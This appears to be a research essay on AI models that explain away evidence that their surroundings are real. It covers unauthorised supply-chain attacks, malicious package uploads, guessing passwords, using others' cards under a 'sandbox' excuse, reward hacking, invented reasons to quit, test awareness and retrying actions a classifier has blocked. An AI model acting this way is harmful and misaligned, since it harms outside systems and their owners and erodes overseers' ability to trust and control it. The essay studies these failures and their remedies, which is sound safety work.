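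The researchers recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because models also say this when it is false. OpenAI has reported such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

That rate is low, but real work is far more common than simulated work in such traffic. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is a simulation and the model recognises 90% of those. With a false-alarm rate of 0.76%, only about 11% of its claims to be in a simulation would be true. The share would be higher in security tests, since many of them really are simulated. A developer who wants to excuse bad behaviour in a test because the model called it a simulation should first show that the model rarely makes the same claim about real systems.

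### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

A model can also suspect that researchers are checking whether it will misbehave, and it may then behave better in the test than it would in real use. Thinking that its victims are simulated can have the opposite effect and make it behave worse. A model can have both suspicions at once, because a test of conduct usually takes place in a simulation.

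In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified this purpose 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation much more often while they worked, and they attacked much less. XenoSpectrum describes a disagreement over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains why they attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment, while Anthropic suspects that changes to its training reduced biased reasoning.

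The published attack rates limit how much of the difference between models test awareness can explain. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in one of 300. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. It would then have had to suspect a test in about 99.4% of its runs to account for the whole difference. For Opus 5, the figure would be about 98%.

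Some recent models come close to such rates. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If Mythos 5 had suspected a test that often and behaved well whenever it did, its attack rate would have fallen from 60% to about 2.4%. That would be most of the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, though 2.4% is still about seven times Mythos 5.1's rate. The comparison is rough because Mythos 5.2 is a different model.

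The remaining difference could reflect unwritten suspicion rather than better alignment, because these figures count only what models write. Heidari and colleagues found that open models could distinguish tests from ordinary chat but almost never mentioned the difference. Awareness might also be a by-product of better conduct, because a model that considers whether an attack is acceptable is more likely to recognize that someone may be testing its judgment on that question.

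In the replays, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack, so whatever improved between models did not reliably stop them once an attack was under way. Opus 5.5 did stop, but after reading its transcripts, the researchers think this may be partly because it was more aware of being tested. To find out how much that awareness mattered, someone would have to weaken the model's internal signal that it is in a test, change nothing else, and count the attacks again.

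### Other developers and other kinds of task

AISI's experiments covered eleven models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. The results for OpenAI's models show that the convenient conclusion can be about what is in scope rather than what is real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) examined Astra's reasoning in the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing. Astra often considered the scope of the exercise and attacked anyway, and in some passages it declared that attacks on outsiders were in scope.

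Opus 4.7 made much the same mistake when it decided it had permission to attack a real company. Järviniemi and colleagues found this kind of reasoning in several models. Some treated a routine message to continue the task as authorisation for the attack, and others accepted harm to bystanders as a side effect. If developers taught models only to recognise the real internet, the models could still use these arguments to justify an attack.

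Anthropic gives one example from outside security. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and rationalised it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. The model acted against its own moral judgement, and may have done so without questioning whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic classes this as a milder form of the fault it found in the security incidents. A single case can't show how common the fault is in business tasks, but it suggests that the fault doesn't depend on hacking or on a false statement about the internet.

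Evidence about other developers' models comes mostly from accidents. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular, the company behind Anthropic's tests, had also mistakenly given some OpenAI models internet access, and that the models hacked a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar problem with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 during an outside company's test. They also cite a September 2026 NBC News report in which Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

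In these accidents, models from at least four developers reached systems they should have left alone, but not all of the models necessarily talked themselves out of a correct conclusion. A model might never have considered whether its target was real, or might have recognized that it was real and continued anyway. For Google's models, the clearest published examples of explaining away good evidence are still Gemini's refusals to believe the date, and those refusals didn't involve justifying an attack.

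## Where the habit may come from in training, and what reduces it

If training taught Mythos 5 to explain away inconvenient facts, its training records should show the habit becoming more common over time. Anthropic searched the records of five models and found plenty of biased reasoning but no such increase.

A language model read training episodes, each an attempt at one task. It flagged an episode if the model being trained recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The table shows the share of episodes flagged at three stages of reinforcement learning.

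| Stage | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Late | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The steady rate is evidence against the simplest explanation, that reinforcement learning kept rewarding biased reasoning. The habit was already present early in this stage, so some of it may come from earlier training, perhaps from the human writing that models learn from first. But reinforcement learning could still have contributed if some flawed tasks rewarded the habit while others discouraged it, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

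Most of the flagged episodes had nothing to do with whether anything was real. Anthropic sorted those from Mythos 5's training by form.

| Form | Share of flagged episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests won't check this" | 42.1% | Decides that restarting a program breaks the rules, but that only the final file counts |
| Making up an excuse to quit | 18.6% | Calls a task infeasible, reconsiders, then declares it impossible |
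| Guessing the answer key | 15.5% | Works out that the answer is 7, but gives 6 because the key probably says 6 |
| Finding a loophole | 12.7% | Decides that a shortcut is within the letter of the rules |
| Explaining away failures | 10.5% | Can't work out why a test fails, and dismisses the failure as unrelated |
| "This isn't real" | 0.5% | Makes up a card's security number because the environment is simulated |

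In the most common kind of episode, the model knew it was breaking a rule and expected to get away with it, which is closer to cheating than to misreading evidence. In nearly a fifth of the episodes, the model conveniently concluded that the task couldn't be done, so a drive to finish tasks can't explain every case. Only about one flagged episode in 200 resembled the PyPI incident, where the model excused its actions on the grounds that its surroundings were fake. Nothing in the training records was nearly as severe as that incident.

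### Reckless acts on mock websites

Anthropic also searched for reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that a model had excused by saying its surroundings were simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. They were concentrated in a group of tasks in which the model operates a website or desktop program through its graphical interface. Some of these tasks were faulty, and when the intended solution was unavailable, the model fabricated data, guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts or bypassed warnings. In one episode, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket but could find no card assigned to it. It noted that paying with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then went ahead, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

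The model was right that these websites were mock-ups, but the tasks could have taught it that unfamiliar systems are probably simulated and that harmful acts in them are therefore acceptable. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model wrote in a successful attempt, including remarks that didn't affect the result. If a model writes "it's a sandbox anyway", pays with someone else's card and earns the reward, it becomes more likely to use the card and to write the excuse.

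Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes how a faulty task can reward misconduct. Some of that model's computer tasks opened on a login screen but provided no password. Honest attempts failed, but trying "admin" and "admin123" might get the model in. When Anthropic built new tasks with the same flaw, every released Claude model it tested tried to guess the login details in every run. Mythos 5.1 also used more serious hacks in about 20% of runs.

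Anthropic concluded that around half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or left openings for it, and temporarily removed them from future training. Its testers had missed many of the openings because they had checked the tasks with older models that were too weak to find them. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments across its whole training mix for various faults. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

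This makes faulty simulated tasks a plausible source of the excuse, but the differences between models don't all support this explanation. In the computer tasks that Anthropic examined most closely, Mythos 5 excused misconduct as simulated in 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late. Opus 5's late rate was higher, at 0.21%, yet Opus 5 behaves much better in tests. Mythos 5.1 was trained on the login-screen tasks and is among the least biased models Anthropic has measured. Exposure to such tasks is therefore not enough to produce the habit, at least when other training works against it.

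The fall from 0.65% to 0.14% is also ambiguous, because an episode counted only if the model did something wrong and said that the simulation excused it. The rate would also fall if the model kept guessing passwords but stopped giving a reason.

### Cheating without an excuse

Flawed tasks may do more to make models reckless than to make them misread evidence. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 environments it knew were hackable. In a simulated security exercise, the researchers told the model that it had real internet access and that everything outside the exercise was out of scope. The model attacked outside infrastructure even after describing that infrastructure as real. In another simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical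 reasons. The model checked that the site appeared to be real, then attacked it to get the answer key.

The same model never carried out an unauthorised attack before it was trained on hackable tasks, so that training caused the attacks. But the trained model did not need to believe it was in a simulation to attack. If Mythos 5 had learned only what this training teaches, it could have called PyPI real and uploaded the package anyway. Some further cause is needed to explain why it said the internet was simulated, such as the false statement in its prompt or the large share of simulations in its training.

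Removing every hackable task is difficult, so developers also try to limit what models learn from cheating. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, discusses a November 2025 Anthropic study. As a model in the study learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it also began to sabotage research and cooperate with bad actors. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but didn't develop the other misconduct. Qi and colleagues recommend this method, called inoculation prompting, for cheating that developers fail to prevent.

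Inoculation might work less well against the simulation excuse. It presumably helps because the model learns to cheat when someone has permitted it. A model that concludes "this is only a sandbox" treats that conclusion as permission, and may do the same where nobody has permitted cheating.

### How Claude models compare

To compare models after training, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model into biased reasoning, such as publishing a malicious package during a security exercise. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. In one example of biased reasoning, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry isn't really attacking the registry.

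Models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. The table compares some of these scores with how the same models behaved in two of Anthropic's simulated replications, one of a capture-the-flag task and one of coding jobs that were impossible to finish without testing or breaking a sandbox's limits.

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Runs with a severely harmful act (capture the flag) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (coding) |
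|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Between 4.7 and 5.9 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.8 | About 4.6 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | About 4 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | About 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes a gradual improvement over time, which is broadly right, although Mythos Preview scored about 2.4 and its successor, Mythos 5, did worse. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, so it treats the improvement as a by-product of other changes to training. The improvement may look larger than it is, because Anthropic chose scenarios that had led to biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models. A newer model could do better partly because the scenarios weren't chosen for its weaknesses.

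The biased-reasoning scores don't predict harm well. Mythos 5 scored slightly better than Opus 4.6 but did severe harm about four times as often, so something besides biased reasoning must have made it more dangerous. It may have been more willing to cause harm, or able to get further with an attack. Mythos 5.1 also did somewhat more harm than Opus 4.6 in the capture-the-flag scenario, although its reasoning score was much better. These tests use different scenarios, and in the replications an automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct, so small differences mean little.

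The mild cases in training also do not predict the scores. During Opus 5's reinforcement learning, its average score improved from 4.4 to 1.7, while the share of its training episodes flagged for biased reasoning stayed at 2.7%. If the mild and severe forms had a common cause, both should have fallen. Anthropic says it does not know how closely the two are related and could not identify a single root cause.

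Reducing one kind of excuse may also leave others in place. In roughly 4,100 simulated sessions, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 engaged in less motivated reasoning than Mythos 5, and less often did serious harm after deciding that its situation wasn't real. But it accepted claims of permission that it couldn't verify about as readily as Mythos 5 did. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when it attacked a real company.

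### The two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic also builds training tasks, which it calls alignment environments, that are meant to teach restraint. In one kind, it makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of a few alignment environments and one without. At the time, it had little evidence that these environments worked and weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic also penalised the version without them for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

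Anthropic now says that removing the alignment environments was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's misconduct. Comparing the two versions can't establish this, because they also differed in other ways. A penalty for unnecessary questions might have had a separate effect. Mythos 5 needed to ask questions like "Is this website part of the exercise?", and a model trained to ask fewer questions may also be less likely to consider them.

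A later experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic took a checkpoint (a saved copy) of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and trained a new branch from it with a wider range of alignment environments. The checkpoint's average biased-reasoning score was 5.2. The score fell to 4.1 in the released Mythos 5, which finished training without these environments, and to 2.8 in the new branch.

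The test was small, using only 12 seeds, the instructions from which Anthropic's auditing tool develops a scenario. The results also varied a good deal, with the middle half of the new branch's scores running from 1 to 4. Anthropic describes only one such branch, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between training runs, which Anthropic had already seen in its alignment tests.

It is also unclear what the branch learned. Alignment environments like those described above reward a model for giving up when its task is blocked, and the incidents that inspired the test scenarios mostly involved blocked tasks. A model that has learned to give up doesn't need an excuse for continuing, so its score could improve even if it judged evidence no more fairly than before. The research model, which usually quit once Anthropic offered it an exit, may have had a similar problem.

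That would still be a useful lesson, but it causes problems if the model learns it too well. Making up an excuse to quit was already the second most common form of biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training. Anthropic no longer thinks the alignment environments caused laziness, but it hasn't published the figures behind that change.

### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have tested simpler remedies on people. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with two new sets of instructions. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

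Asking participants to be fair didn't help. They still found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and still reported that their views had become more extreme. Those who imagined the opposite result showed much less of this bias. Lord and colleagues argued that people mostly go wrong because they fail to think of other possibilities, so appealing to their good intentions doesn't address the problem. People who already feel impartial see nothing to change when they are asked to be impartial.

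Explaining the opposite outcome, or counter-explanation, works in a similar way. In 1982, Craig Anderson used the invented firefighters again and found that people held on to a discredited belief less firmly if they had also explained why the reverse might be true. In a 1980 study, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. Writing down a reason against their answer made them less overconfident, but writing down a reason for it made little difference.

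The method can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently became surer that the real outcome had been likely. Thinking of two ways did not have this effect. Thinking of ten was hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives.

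A language model may avoid that problem because it can easily write ten counterarguments. But it can write fluent arguments for almost anything, so writing them should do little to change its confidence.

Such prompts have not done well in tests on models. He and colleagues found that telling a model it might be wrong barely changed belief entrenchment. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on questions designed to reveal four groups of biases. The table shows how much better or worse the models did with neutral prompts than with biased ones.

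| Bias | Change with the neutral prompt |
|---|---|
| Picking an answer because of its place in a list | Independence from position improved by 40.5% |
| Relying on social stereotypes | Accuracy improved by 5.9% |
| Being swayed by how information is presented | Accuracy fell by 1.1% |
| Misjudging probabilities and decisions | Accuracy fell by 4.4% |

The prompts helped most with a simple habit that a model can easily correct once someone points it out. They made the models slightly worse on questions about probabilities and decisions, the group closest to estimating whether the internet is real. None of the four groups tested how a model reads evidence against something it already believes. Huang and colleagues list that problem under social and belief-related biases, but their questions for that group were about stereotypes.

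They also tried activation steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs. This reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. Llama's other abilities hardly declined, but Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points on other benchmarks when the researchers steered against judgement biases.

The instruction that worked in 1984 was more specific than "you might be wrong". A comparable question for the research model would be "Would you have taken this certificate as a sign of a simulation if its fingerprint had *not* matched the published one?" The model had counted both flaws and the absence of flaws as signs of a replica, so an honest answer would have shown that, by its own reasoning, the certificate was not evidence either way. Anthropic could replay the deliberation with this question, with a general request for fairness, and with neither, and compare how often the model reached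 the wrong conclusion.

### Admitting bias and acting on it

Anthropic asked the research model more bluntly whether its one-sided reading of the evidence was biased. The model always conceded at least some bias, but it changed its conclusion in only 28% of answers. This may be because the model only had to accept or reject a verdict, whereas Lord and colleagues' instruction makes people do the comparison themselves.

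In one of the answers that did revise the conclusion, the model said it would rewrite a section of its notes to record only verified facts. That could matter more than admitting the bias, because an agent reads its notes again later, possibly after compaction has removed the conversation containing the admission. Anthropic does not report whether the research model left its targets alone after conceding.

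Another of its experiments does allow a comparison between what models admit and what they do. Anthropic gave nine models the transcripts of three incidents, presenting the earlier actions as their own. In some replays it asked the models about bias just after a harmful step, and in others it let them take the next turn. Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers about its own transcript. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted it almost every time, whichever transcript they were given.

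Yet when Opus 5 took over the research model's run just before the attacks on neighbouring machines began, it almost never held back. Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time. The two models were equally ready to admit bias, so Anthropic could infer little from their admissions about what they would do. Opus 5 may have thought that the reasoning was one-sided but its conclusion was still correct. A model may also learn to answer contritely when asked about its faults without learning to look for them while it works.

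Researchers can ask a fresh copy of the model to judge the evidence, so they don't need the original to confess. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 and the research model recognised signs of the real internet much more often than the originals had. People can't be tested this way because they can't forget what they just did. The copy should see the evidence without the original's reasoning, because a persuasive excuse can also mislead an automated reviewer.

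But a better judgement helps only if it affects what the original model does. If the software only adds the copy's verdict to the transcript, the original model can explain it away or stop taking it into account, as Mythos 5 did with reminders about scope after a few turns. It would be more reliable for the software to block the model from uploading a package or logging in to an outside system until a fresh copy had judged that the target belonged to the exercise. Anthropic tested how fresh copies interpret evidence, but did not test an arrangement like this.

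### Limits that don't depend on belief

Prohibitions and a permitted way to quit have changed models' behavior most reliably, and neither requires a model to change its mind about what is real. After the incidents, Anthropic advised outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

The difference between a claim and an instruction matters because a claim can turn out to be false. If a model reads "you do not have internet access" and then reaches a website, it has to doubt one or the other, unless it assumes the internet is simulated. An instruction not to use the internet avoids this conflict because it applies whatever the model finds. Anthropic also tells testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, since agents often look beyond the intended limits when a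 task can't be solved.

In Anthropic's capture-the-flag replication, recognising that systems were real did not always prevent harm. In 24% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it encountered were bots or actors. A rule against contacting anyone outside the exercise would cover those people too, unless the model decided they were part of it.

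Developers can also use a separate system to block a model's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs. Anthropic applied this classifier to three of the incidents and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier also blocked.

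The classifier would have stopped only 7% of the research model's actions. It was instructed to allow the intended activity of a capture-the-flag task, and this run resembled an ordinary one unusually closely. The few blocks would have worked, because the research model rarely resumed its attack after a block. To stop the rest of the actions, the classifier would have had to infer, without being told, that the machines belonged to strangers.
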